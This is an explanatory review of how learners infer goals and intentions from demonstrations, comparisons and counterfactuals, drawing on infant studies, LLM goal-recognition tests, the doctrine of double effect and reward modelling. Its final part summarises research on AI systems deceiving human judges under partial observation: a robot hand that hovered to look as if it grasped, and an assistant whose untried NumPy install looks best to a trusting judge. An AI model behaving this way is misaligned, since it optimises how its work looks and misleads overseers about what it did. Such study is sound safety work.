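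*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) describes a related method that identifies what any plan for a goal must achieve along the way, and gives less weight to requirements that several candidate goals share. For example, picking up a cup gets little weight when every candidate goal involves coffee.

If the trip succeeds, a photograph of the cup on the desk distinguishes the two goals, which film of four steps could not do. A finished output is often more useful than the first half of a demonstration for learning only which result a person wanted, but this changes if the person fails.

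### Failed attempts

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether 18-month-olds could tell what an adult was trying to do without seeing it done. He built five toys that the children could not have seen before. One was a small dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard enough. Others involved hanging a loop on a prong or pressing a recessed button with a stick to sound a buzzer.

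Forty children took part, in four groups of ten. One group saw the adult perform the full act with each toy, three times. Another saw three failed attempts with each toy. With the dumbbell, the adult pulled and a hand slipped off the end. With the loop, the adult let go too far to the left, then too far to the right, then too low. The adult didn't say anything about failing or look disappointed. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

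The other two groups were controls. Children in one received the toys with no demonstration, to check whether they would work out what to do from the toys alone. In the other, the adult handled each toy for as long as in the demonstrations but didn't perform or attempt the act, to check whether children play more with things an adult has touched. The person who scored the videos did not know which group a child was in.

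Children who saw failed attempts performed the intended act in 80 percent of trials, against 76 percent for those who saw the act completed. The rate was 24 percent for controls who saw no demonstration and 20 percent for those who saw the adult only handle the toys. Children who saw failures took about five seconds on average to produce the act, against four for those who saw it completed, a difference that was not statistically significant. They therefore weren't slowly working out what the toys could do.

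They could easily have copied the failures instead. Nine of the ten children who saw the adult merely handle the toys copied at least one of those arbitrary movements, so children of this age do imitate what they see. (Which of an adult's means they choose to copy is a separate matter.)

In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a person or a machine fail to pull the dumbbell apart. The machine had pincers that gripped the ends and slipped off much as fingers did. Afterwards, 60 percent of the children in the person group pulled the toy apart, compared with only 10 percent in the machine group. Both groups had watched closely and neither seemed frightened. Apparently the movement alone was not enough, and the children had to see it as something a person was doing. Meltzoff tested this with only one toy, so the result is less certain for the loop or the button.

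As Meltzoff notes, the adult was only pretending to try to pull the dumbbell apart. The children inferred the goal that such behaviour usually has, and anyone who learns from demonstrations can make the same mistake about a person who is pretending.

The dumbbell was in one piece before and after the adult touched it, so photographs of the result would look the same whether the adult had tried to open it or left it alone. This is the clearest case of a goal that can be inferred from behaviour but not from its result.

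A comparison could still reveal the goal if the adult looked at photographs of the toy whole and in two halves and said which one they had wanted. But somebody would have to think of pulling the toy apart to make the second photograph. The children had never seen the toy open, and they got the idea from watching the adult's hands slip. In practice, then, a demonstration can draw attention to an option that the person designing the comparisons hasn't thought of. This doesn't support the strong claim, which is about what any set of comparisons could reveal.

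### Plans that go wrong

The failures in Meltzoff's study were slips of the hand, but people also plan badly. Suppose the desk is behind a locked door and the key hangs in the kitchen. Someone walks five steps to the door with their coffee, remembers the key and walks back. Most people watching would guess that the desk is the goal, even before the person reaches for the key. Ramírez and Geffner's rule can't yet distinguish the desk from the sofa on the other side of the kitchen. Walking to the door and back wastes ten steps whichever one the person is going to, so D is the same for both.

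Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deal with such cases in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Their model assumes that people plan only a limited way ahead, act on that partial plan, and plan again when it runs out. A person going to the desk may well set off without thinking about the lock, while a person going to the sofa has no reason to approach the door. Many earlier models instead treat mistakes as random lapses by someone who otherwise knows the best action.

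Their program keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan that someone with that goal might have made. When it observes a new action, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. It can infer goals from behaviour that includes backtracking, and even from failures that the agent can't undo. For example, a person who drops the only key down a drain never reaches the desk, so no photograph will show the cup there.

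Allowing for more mistakes also means that a learner can conclude less from any one action. In the example with two doors, lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 reduces the probability of the desk from 0.88 to 0.55. A model of how people plan badly is more useful than a general allowance for error, because it predicts which mistakes someone with a particular goal is likely to make.

### Goals and beliefs

An observer can also explain a puzzling action by supposing that the person believes something false. Someone who leaves by the left door may want to reach the desk, or they may want to sit on the sofa and not know that a colleague has swapped the desk and the sofa since yesterday.

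In the earlier example, suppose the observer still thinks the two goals equally likely, but allows a 10 percent chance that the person has the positions of the desk and sofa the wrong way round. The probability that the person's goal is the desk then falls from 0.88 to 0.80. If the observer puts the chance of a mix-up at 50 percent, the probability falls to 0.50, and the choice of door gives no information about the goal.

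More films of people leaving the kitchen won't help distinguish the two explanations if the mistaken belief stays the same. A longer film might, because a person who reaches the desk, looks around and then walks to the sofa has shown both what they wanted and what they wrongly believed. A photograph of them on the sofa would show only where they ended up.

Both main methods avoid the problem by assumption. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting situation. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole maze, and leave inferring beliefs and goals together to later work. Their good results therefore come from cases where the observer already knows what the person believes.

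### Where the candidate goals come from

The experiments with mazes and blocks also simplified the problem by giving the program a list of possible goals. If the person with the coffee took the left door to open a window, but the list contains only the desk and the sofa, the program will assign a probability of 0.88 to the desk, which is the wrong goal. Observing more of the trip may raise that probability further.

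*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a program that generates its own guesses about a person's goal. If someone stacking lettered blocks puts the letter i on top of n, the program proposes words containing "in", such as "pink". It then uses Bayesian inference to test these guesses against the person's actions. Such a program still needs a vocabulary. In a kitchen, it would need information about what people do there, which is the sort of broad knowledge that language models have.

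Recent tests of language models have mostly had them choose a goal from a list. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models standard problems about stacking blocks, delivering packages, moving goods around a dock and following a student around a campus. Each prompt described the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals (about 14 on average) and some of the actions the agent had taken. The model had to give each goal a probability, and its answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest probability or tied for it.

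For comparison, the researchers used a conventional program that works out which actions every plan for a goal must include and counts how many have occurred. It was correct 44.8 percent of the time with a tenth of the actions visible and 98.8 percent with all of them. Over the same range, GPT-OSS, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, rose from 67.3 to 96.9 percent, and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, rose from 47.3 to 78.5 percent. The older GPT-4o barely improved, from 44.3 to 44.8 percent. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o did worse with three tenths of the actions visible than with one tenth, falling to 37 and 32 percent. Qwen 3.5, a small Alibaba model, reached only 24.5 percent with all the actions visible, often because it gave no usable answer.

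GPT-OSS's early lead over the conventional program is partly an effect of the scoring. With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS named almost five goals per problem, while the conventional program named 1.3. A smaller share of GPT-OSS's goals were correct, 28 percent against 39. With every action visible, GPT-OSS moved slightly ahead on this measure, at 94 percent against 89.

Surprisingly, the small model GPT-OSS did much better than GPT-5.4. One likely reason is that GPT-OSS generated between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200. The prompt also asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that hadn't already reasoned through the problem had to give its probabilities before doing so. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether reversing the order would help. Their results are therefore better evidence of how these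 models performed under one procedure than of how much language models can infer from behaviour at their best.

In the dock problems, GPT-5.4 saw every action of plans that averaged about 52 steps and still failed to identify the goal in almost half of them. A reader who follows all the actions can work out the final arrangement and check which goal it satisfies. GPT-5.4 sometimes lost track, and in one case mistook a finished sequence for an unfinished one. A picture of the final arrangement would have made that tracking unnecessary. A complete demonstration may contain everything needed to identify the goal and still be harder for a particular learner to use than the finished output.

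### A known goal and an unknown plan

An observer who is sure of someone's goal may still not know which plan they are following. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) measures uncertainty about the goal and about the plan separately. For goals, it finds the longest opening sequence of actions that plans for two different goals share. For plans, it uses a stricter measure, the longest opening that any two plans share, including plans for the same goal.

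If only the desk lies beyond the left door, the person's first step through it reveals the goal. But the short route past the laptop and the long route around it may be the same for another three steps, and until they split, an observer can't tell which plan the person is following. An observer who only wants the desk lamp on when the person arrives needs to know just the goal, but a robot that will carry the coffee itself next time also needs to know the plan.

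Once the routes divide, the film shows which one the person took. The longer route keeps the cup away from the laptop, passes the window and takes three seconds more. Any of these could be the reason for the detour or only a side effect of it.

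## Telling means from side effects

A robot that takes over the coffee trip needs to preserve only what the person chose the detour for. If the person was avoiding the laptop, a quicker route that also avoids it would be an improvement. If they went that way for the view, the robot doesn't need the detour at all.

Philosophers and lawyers studied this difference long before research on robot learning began, because moral and legal judgements often depend on whether a person caused a harm as a means to an end or only foresaw it as a side effect.

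### Double effect and the two bombers

The doctrine of double effect holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend only to save their own life. In a modern example, a doctor gives a dying patient a large dose of morphine. The doctrine permits this if the doctor means to relieve pain and merely foresees an earlier death, but not if the doctor means to bring the death forward. (In fact, the belief that pain relief with opioids tends to hasten death is mistaken.)

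The doctrine excuses a harmful side effect only if the good result is important enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions also require people to look for less harmful ways of achieving that result. For example, the doctrine would not excuse a doctor who gave someone with kidney stones enough morphine to kill them, even if the doctor only wanted to stop the pain.

The standard illustration involves two wartime pilots. In Bratman's version, quoted in Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, the terror bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the population and so weaken the enemy. The strategic bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory. He knows that the bombs will also destroy the school next door, and has worried about it, but has decided that the military gain outweighs the deaths. The deaths are a means to victory for the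 terror bomber but a side effect for the strategic bomber. The example has a historical background in British bombing orders, which in June 1940 required crews to identify and aim at particular targets, but by November only to aim at the centre of a city.

The main objection to the doctrine is the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the chosen means that it is hard to say whether the person intends them. A doctor who performs an abortion to save the mother's life could describe the death of the fetus as part of the means or as a regretted side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have found no clear way to decide between such descriptions.

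Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, objects instead that the story leaves out what the pilots believe. Perhaps both believe that either killing children or destroying munitions would weaken the enemy. Then the terror bomber chose to aim at children when a better target would have worked as well, which is wrong for a simpler reason than double effect. Or perhaps each pilot believes that only his own plan would work. Then the strategic bomber might have done the same as the terror bomber if he had held the terror bomber's beliefs, and it is hard to see why we should judge them differently. Di Nucci adds that Bratman himself remarked that the strategic bomber might be just as willing to bomb the school if he had no other target.

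This may be a good objection to the doctrine, but pilots who differ only in their beliefs are very useful for comparing kinds of data, because they have different intentions even though they want the same things and act the same way.

### A test for intended outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed a test for telling intended outcomes from side effects in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Under this test, a person intended an outcome of their action if some other action would have been at least as good for them had it been certain to produce the same outcome.

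Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the car were going to burn anyway, Bob would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. If he were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would leave the garage alone.

To apply the test to the pilots, suppose both give 10 points to the enemy's surrender, −2 to the civilian deaths and −1 to flying the raid. Both know the raid will burn the factory and kill civilians, and both expect surrender to follow. The terror bomber thinks only the deaths will cause the surrender, and the strategic bomber thinks only the burnt factory will. Each scores the raid at 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 and staying at home at zero, so both fly.

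Now suppose the civilians will die whether or not the pilot flies, perhaps because another squadron is on its way. The terror bomber can stay home and still expect surrender, which is worth 10 − 2 = 8. That is better than the 7 he expects from flying, so he intends the deaths. If the strategic bomber stays home, he expects the deaths but no surrender, and scores −2. He would still rather fly, so the deaths are a side effect for him.

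| Situation | Terror bomber | Strategic bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the raid | 7 | 7 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |
| Staying at home when civilians will die anyway | 8 | −2 |
| Staying at home when the factory will burn anyway | 0 | 10 |
| Flying the raid after the town has emptied | −1 | 9 |

A further condition stops side effects from counting as intended just because they accompany something the person wants. If the fire and the deaths were both certain, the strategic bomber would score 8 by staying at home, which is also better than 7. But he would stay at home even if only the fire were certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if certain, would remove the person's reason to act, and this set excludes the deaths.

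They consider sets of outcomes because people can have several reasons for an action. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he gains 50 points from each death. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. If Sibella were about to die instead, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Testing the deaths one at a time would therefore suggest that he intended neither. He loses his reason to plant the bomb only if both would die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

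The answer also depends on which alternative the test considers. In another example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working, he took the job for the money and to impress her. If the alternative was a different job at the same pay, which would have pleased his parents, he took it only to impress her. Pairwise comparisons have an advantage here because they record the rejected option.

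The problem of closeness remains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley heading for five people. A bystander can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before reaching the five. If their model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the bystander intends the collision but not the death, since the trolley would have stopped even if the man had survived. If the model treats them as one event, the bystander intends the death. They suggest treating the two as one event when the bystander can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

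The test can't distinguish between two pilots who both believe that either the deaths or the fire alone would bring surrender. For each pilot, staying at home is worth 8 if the deaths are certain and 10 if the fire is, so by this test both pilots intend the deaths and the fire. Yet one may have planned the raid around the school and the other around the factory. The same difficulty arises when a person settles on the left of two equally good routes without preferring it. Scores and beliefs don't determine which of two sufficient means a person has adopted, but on Bratman's theory of plans, adopting one rather than the other is a difference in intention.

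Ward and colleagues object to a later step in the 2018 account, which requires an intended result to be the best one the person thinks possible. They imagine a program that recommends videos and scores a point whenever the user keeps watching. Sometimes users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the program the best possible score but has nothing to do with what it recommends. The 2018 account implies that the program intends this result. In Ward and colleagues' version, agents can intend only what they believe they can influence.

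### Intention in law

Criminal law often treats foreseen side effects almost as severely as means. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) distinguishes direct intent, where a person aims at a result, from oblique intent, where they know their actions are virtually certain to cause it. Means count as directly intended, even if the person dislikes them. In 1960 an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.

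The usual example of oblique intent is a plane owner who puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The owner doesn't want the passengers to die but knows that they will if the bomb explodes. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) assigns 100 points to the insurance money, 1 to going shopping instead and some negative number to the deaths. Even if the passengers were going to die anyway, the owner would still plant the bomb for the money, so the deaths are a side effect by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, although English law can still treat them as murder.

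Ashton therefore also defines oblique intent, which covers any side effect that the person thinks is almost certain, either because of the action itself or if the plan succeeds. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding. The deaths are unlikely overall, but they are certain if the owner gets the money, so the owner obliquely intends them.

By the same reasoning, the strategic bomber obliquely intends to kill the civilians. Proving this would require evidence of what he foresaw, such as a map in his briefing papers with the school marked on it, but not of what he valued. A robot learning a task from someone needs to know what that person directly intends, because people foresee many bad side effects that they would be happy for the robot to avoid.

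### Blocking an effect

*Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) builds on Anscombe's account of intention and explains that observation alone often can't show what an action is for, because the action's effects occur together. Someone who practises a sport loses weight, becomes fitter, lives longer and wins medals, and even a complete list of these effects wouldn't show which ones the person wanted.

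Compagno's solution, called interference, is to block one effect and see whether the person carries on. If athletes train just as much after a ban on entering competitions, they probably weren't training for the medals. Some effects are hard to block separately. If people become fit by losing weight, preventing the weight loss would prevent the fitness too. Compagno suggests blocking fitness instead, with a protein-free diet. Athletes who keep training on that diet weren't doing it to be fit, and may have wanted to lose weight.

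The method can miss a reason when someone has more than one. Suppose an athlete values fitness and medals at five points each, and the training itself at minus three. A ban on competing removes the medals but leaves training with a net value of two points, so the athlete carries on, even though medals were half of its appeal. The athlete would stop only if training brought neither fitness nor medals.

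Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask what the person would do if an outcome were certain, and Compagno asks what they would do if it were impossible. In the pilots' case, deaths are easier to make impossible than certain, because someone can evacuate the town. The raid then burns the factory and kills nobody. The terror bomber expects no surrender, so the raid is worth −1 and that pilot stays at home. The strategic bomber still flies, because the raid is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

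Ward and colleagues prove that changes in behaviour can reveal an agent's intentions without any knowledge of its beliefs or values, as long as the agent always chooses the best option in whatever circumstances it meets and departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. They apply this to an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in varied places did go for the coin, although an observer couldn't have told the two kinds of agent apart by watching them win the original levels.

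Changing the circumstances can also affect more than the researcher meant it to. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. But it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a pilot who hears that the town is empty may suspect that the factory has closed.

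### Which data separate the pilots

Suppose someone shows the pilots pictures of how the war might end and asks them to compare these outcomes. Both give 10 points to surrender without civilian deaths, 8 to surrender with deaths, 0 to no surrender and no deaths, and −2 to deaths without surrender. They would answer every comparison the same way, so their answers would not reveal which pilot intends the deaths, no matter how many comparisons they made.

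Films of whole raids don't help either if they include the end of the war. The pilots disagree about what will make the enemy surrender, but when a film shows whether the enemy surrendered, that disagreement disappears and each pilot adds up the same scores.

Watching the original raid is just as uninformative. With the rationality parameter at 1, the terror bomber and the strategic bomber each fly with a probability of 99.9 percent, so a learner who starts with even odds between them still has even odds after one raid, or after a thousand raids in the same circumstances.

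Once the town is empty, the terror bomber has a 27 percent chance of flying, and the strategic bomber has a chance of over 99.9 percent. If the pilot flies, the learner should raise the probability that he is a strategic bomber from 50 to 79 percent. If he stays home, the learner can be more than 99.9 percent sure that he is a terror bomber.

The learner can get the same information from a pairwise comparison, by telling the pilot that the town is empty and asking whether he would rather fly or stay at home. This works because the pilot has to predict for himself what the raid would achieve, so his answer depends on his beliefs as well as his values. Nobody has to evacuate a real town, so such questions are much easier to arrange than demonstrations. But the pilot doesn't have to act on his answer, so a terror bomber who wants to look like a strategic bomber can say that he would fly.

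The strong claim therefore fails for the difference between means and side effects. Comparisons can reveal this difference if they offer a choice of actions in suitably varied circumstances, and demonstrations need the same variety to reveal it.

The learner also has to allow for pilots having different beliefs. If it assumes that every pilot expects the burnt factory to end the war, it can't easily explain why the terror bomber refuses a raid on an empty town, since that raid should be worth 9. It may infer that he enjoys killing civilians, although he counts the deaths as a cost, just as the strategic bomber does. A robot with the resulting reward function might keep bombing after the surrender.

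A single demonstration sometimes includes enough choices to separate means from side effects. If the town empties every night and the pilot can choose when to fly, the strategic bomber will go at night and the terror bomber by day. Defenders of double effect would expect this of the strategic bomber, since people who regret causing a harm usually try to reduce it. A record that starts with the planning of the raid would therefore be more useful than a film of the bombs falling.

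### What people infer from one action

People often attribute intentions after seeing only one action. To study how, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, asked 100 people about Hank, a man who diverts a runaway trolley from a main track to a side track. Across 11 versions of the story, each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether Hank threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track, whether he did it in order to save those on the main track, and whether it was morally permissible.

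In every version, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save people than to kill people, even though he did both. They were most likely to say he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he diverted the trolley towards his brother.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the participants' answers with the predictions of a model that, like Baker and colleagues', uses inverse planning. The model infers both what Hank wants and which results he intended, starting from the assumption that he probably doesn't want anyone dead. Overall, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the answers.

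This account explains why one action is sometimes enough to reveal an intention. Someone who values all lives equally has no reason to divert a trolley from one stranger to five, so if Hank does it, he may well want the five dead. Diverting it from five strangers to one makes sense even if he doesn't want anyone dead. The raid makes equal sense for both pilots, so it doesn't reveal how their intentions differ.

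The close fit is less impressive because the model had five adjustable numbers, although a version with three still reached 0.95. Moral disapproval may also have affected the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. For instance, they may say that someone who diverts a trolley onto a worker to spare a rare wildflower intended the worker's death, but not say this of someone who does it to save five people. The participants in the trolley experiment judged Hank's morals as well as his intentions, so disapproval could explain part of the pattern. But killing a man to spare a flower is also some evidence of wanting him dead, so bias is hard to separate from reasonable inference.

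Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also describe a case in which the first action would be misleading on its own. One person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and an empty track branches off the side track. Someone throws a switch that sends the trolley towards the five, intending to throw a second switch that will send it onto the empty track and save all six. If a clip ended after the first switch, the person would seem to be trying to harm the five.

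### When infants copy an odd method

A learner who can't ask questions or change the circumstances can still consider what else the person could have done. In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király tested whether 14-month-olds do this. As *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes the experiment, an adult turned on a light panel by bending over and touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her with her hands resting on the table, and others saw her wrapped in a cloth that covered her hands, as if she were cold. Infants who had seen her hands free tended to copy the forehead touch, while the others tended to use their hands.

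The infants may have been working out whether the method mattered. An adult whose hands are free has presumably chosen to use her forehead, whereas one whose hands are under a cloth has little choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly count an action as intended only if the person had at least one alternative.

*Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) repeated the experiment and found a similar result. Ten of 14 infants copied the forehead touch when the adult's hands were free, compared with four of 14 when they were occupied. The paper also tested a simpler explanation, that the unusual sight of the adult with her hands occupied distracts infants from what she does with her head. When another group got used to that sight first, 11 of 15 infants copied the forehead touch, even though the adult's hands were still occupied. Infants who were reasoning that she had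 no alternative should have used their hands.

Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2011, that infants copy an action when the adult's posture is similar to their own and the action has a visible effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that the results behind this theory have other explanations too.

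*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017), a later study, found no sign of the original difference. Ten of 20 infants copied the forehead touch within 20 seconds when the adult's hands were covered, and four of ten did when they were visible. A study with only ten infants in one group could easily miss a moderate effect, but the small difference it found was in the opposite direction from the original.

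Infants of this age can clearly copy an unusual method after watching it. There is much weaker evidence that they copy it because they think the adult chose it. Each infant saw only one version of the event, so any who reasoned about the adult's hands must have imagined what she would have done if she could have used them.

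## Judging how a result was reached

People often care how a result came about, and economists and philosophers had ways to include this in a ranking long before reward models existed. This counts against the third premise of the argument for demonstrations, which is that a comparison gives only a ranking of finished outputs.

### The most comfortable chair

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) imagines a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted to sit in it if the host insisted, but doesn't want to grab it, so they take a plainer one. Sen calls the final arrangement of people and chairs the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes the process, particularly who did the choosing. Someone who considers only the culmination outcome will think the guest chose badly, but the guest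 may have chosen the best comprehensive outcome available.

A program whose reward function scores only the chair would infer from a film of the guest sitting down that the guest likes the plain chair best, and a robot host with that reward function would lead them to it. Comparisons could correct the mistake. If the guest watched films of three ways the party might go, they would rank being led to the comfortable chair first, taking the plain one second and grabbing the comfortable one last. The guest could not have demonstrated their first choice, because it depends on what the host does.

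Sen also mentions someone who prefers mangoes to apples but won't take the last mango from a bowl. This person would take a mango from a full bowl, so no single score for "taking a mango" fits them. A score for "taking the last mango" does fit, but a program can learn it only if the films show the bowl.

The act of choosing also matters to Sen because people sometimes have to choose before they have made up their minds. Someone comparing clips can be in the same position if the screen won't let them continue without an answer, and their answer may then not reflect any ranking.

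### Turning a rule into a ranking

Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right as long as no available alternative has a better outcome. It seems to conflict with ordinary morality, which holds, for example, that Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. If broken promises are bad, two are presumably worse than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that philosophers avoid this conflict by counting the act itself as part of its outcome and letting the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person. Abe can then rank an outcome in which he keeps his promise and the others break theirs above one in which only he breaks his, and a bystander can rank them differently.

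This works for many moral rules. A philosopher converts a rule by ranking the outcome of everything it permits above the outcome of everything it forbids, so the ranking gives the same verdicts as the rule. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* names Dreier, Peterson and Portmore among those who think that every plausible moral theory has such a counterpart, and Brown among those who disagree. One of Brown's cases is a dilemma in which everything a person could do is wrong. An ordinary ranking of a few options has something at the top, so it makes at least one of them permissible. Peterson suggests a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. But scores can't represent a circular ranking, so the Bradley-Terry rule can't either.

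Critics object that such rankings are gimmicks and that they get the explanation backwards. They argue that Abe should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise because breaking it would be wrong. On the converted theory, breaking it is wrong because he should prefer that outcome. Some defenders accept the converted theory's order of explanation and argue that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes. Others want the ranking only as a tool. Seth Lazar, for example, converts his own moral theory so that he can apply decision theory when people don't know what their actions will lead to, but he doesn't think the converted version explains why anything is right.

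Knowing why a person makes a choice helps predict what they will do next. Suppose one person thinks we should do whatever produces the most pleasure. Another thinks we should do whatever God wills, and that God wills whatever produces the most pleasure. The two approve of the same acts. But if the second person became convinced that God wanted something else, their choices would change and the first person's wouldn't.

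A ranking can reflect how a result was reached without recording why the process matters. Reward functions have the same limitation, whether a program infers them from demonstrations or comparisons.

### What people respond to in a clip

Most researchers who learn rewards from comparisons of clips have assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that this treats every preference as a preference about outcomes. The assumption builds a version of the third premise into the learning method, even when the people comparing the clips have watched every movement.

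Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret instead. A clip's regret is how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best available decisions. When nothing depends on chance, it is

V(start) − (r(clip) + V(end))

where r(clip) is the total reward during the clip, and V is the best score that anyone could still get from that point on.

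The reward function for the coffee trip gives 10 points for reaching the desk and takes off half a point for each second. The best route from the start takes eight seconds, so V(start) is 6. In one clip, the person walks towards the desk for two seconds. They lose 1 point and are six seconds away, where V is 7, so the regret is 6 − (−1 + 7) = 0. In another clip, the person walks the wrong way for two seconds. They also lose 1 point, but are ten seconds from the desk, where V is 5, so the regret is 6 − (−1 + 5) = 2. Both clips have the same total reward, so the usual model predicts an even split. With the rationality parameter at 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 88 percent of the time.

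The two models give the same result for whole trips that start in the same place and don't depend on chance. The long way round the laptop has a regret of 0 and a score of 6, and the short way has a regret of 1 and a score of 5, so the difference is 1 in both models. The models differ on fragments of trips, which make up much of the data in robotics. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that scrapes a wall while escaping from a crash, and another that is still speeding towards the wall. The second car has the higher total reward because it hasn't hit anything yet.

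The two models also make different predictions when luck is involved. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a better outcome than someone who sensibly keeps their money. The usual model predicts that people will prefer the winner's clip, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the clip with the better decision, regardless of the outcome.

To find out which model fits real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface, and the grid also contained coins and roadblocks. After practicing, people compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 comparisons from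 50 people.

The researchers measured each model's fit by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answers people actually gave. The loss was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret. This is roughly equivalent to giving people's answers probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 percent, so regret was the better model but still left a lot unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

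Reward functions learned with the regret model also produced better driving when there were few comparisons. With more comparisons, both models led to nearly perfect driving. Knox and colleagues had gathered some of the comparisons solely to help the usual model, which did worse than random driving when trained without them.

The experimenters had taught these people the goal and the costs, so the study tests how people judge progress towards a goal they were given, not whether comparisons reveal goals they already had. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find, and the regret model still fitted better, but the assumption would be less safe for someone judging surgery or chess. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that the wording of the question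 can influence which one they judge.

The result is still enough to reject the third premise for clips like these, because people considered where the behaviour was leading as well as what it had already achieved. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that total reward is simpler, which is partly why many researchers continue to use it. The resulting reward function can miss some of what people put into their answers.

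### What the log leaves out

Judges can only respond to the parts of a process they see. In an early case, a simulated robot hand seemed to grasp an object because it hovered between the object and the camera. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what training does when judges see only part of what an AI system did.

In their model, a judge looks at a record, such as a log, and forms a belief about what probably happened. The judge scores each record by averaging over the possibilities, then chooses between records by the Bradley-Terry rule. An ordinary learner treats the judge's choices as if the judge had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each kind of behaviour looks to the judge.

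In one of their examples, an AI assistant has installed the programming language Python and can also try to install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. By default, the installer writes to the log only if something goes wrong, so a successful installation leaves the same log as not trying at all. The assistant can choose a "verbose" setting that reports success too, but the user dislikes reading the long log it produces.

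Suppose a successful installation scores 5 points, a failed one −1 and not trying 0, with 1 point deducted for the long log. Attempts succeed half the time. If the log has no message about NumPy, a trusting judge thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant installed it quietly, and so values the log at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points. A suspicious judge puts the chance at 10 percent and values the same log at 0.5 points. The table gives each behaviour's average score and how it looks to each judge.

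| What the assistant does | True score | To a trusting judge | To a suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries a quiet installation | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries a verbose installation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

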